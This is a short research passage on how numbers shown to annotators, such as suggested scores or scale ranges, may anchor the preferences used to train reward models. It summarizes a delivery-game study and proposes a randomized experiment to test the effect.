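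Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues came closer to testing an anchor by showing some participants a number beside each path in the delivery game, then training on their choices. With most dataset sizes, an algorithm that assumed people were using the displayed measure learned rewards that produced nearly perfect play more often from these choices than from those of people who saw no numbers. Displayed numbers can therefore affect the learned reward as well as the choices. These numbers helped because they came from the game's true scoring rules. Misleading numbers could also affect the reward, but nobody has tested this.

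A direct test would randomly assign annotators to two forms that differ only in a suggested score or in the range of the scale, train a reward model on each group's ratings, and count how often the two models rank new pairs of responses differently. A third group using one of the same forms would show how often the rankings differ between models trained on ratings from identical forms. The suggested scores would have to favor some recognizable kind of response, such as long ones, because random suggestions would mostly add noise.
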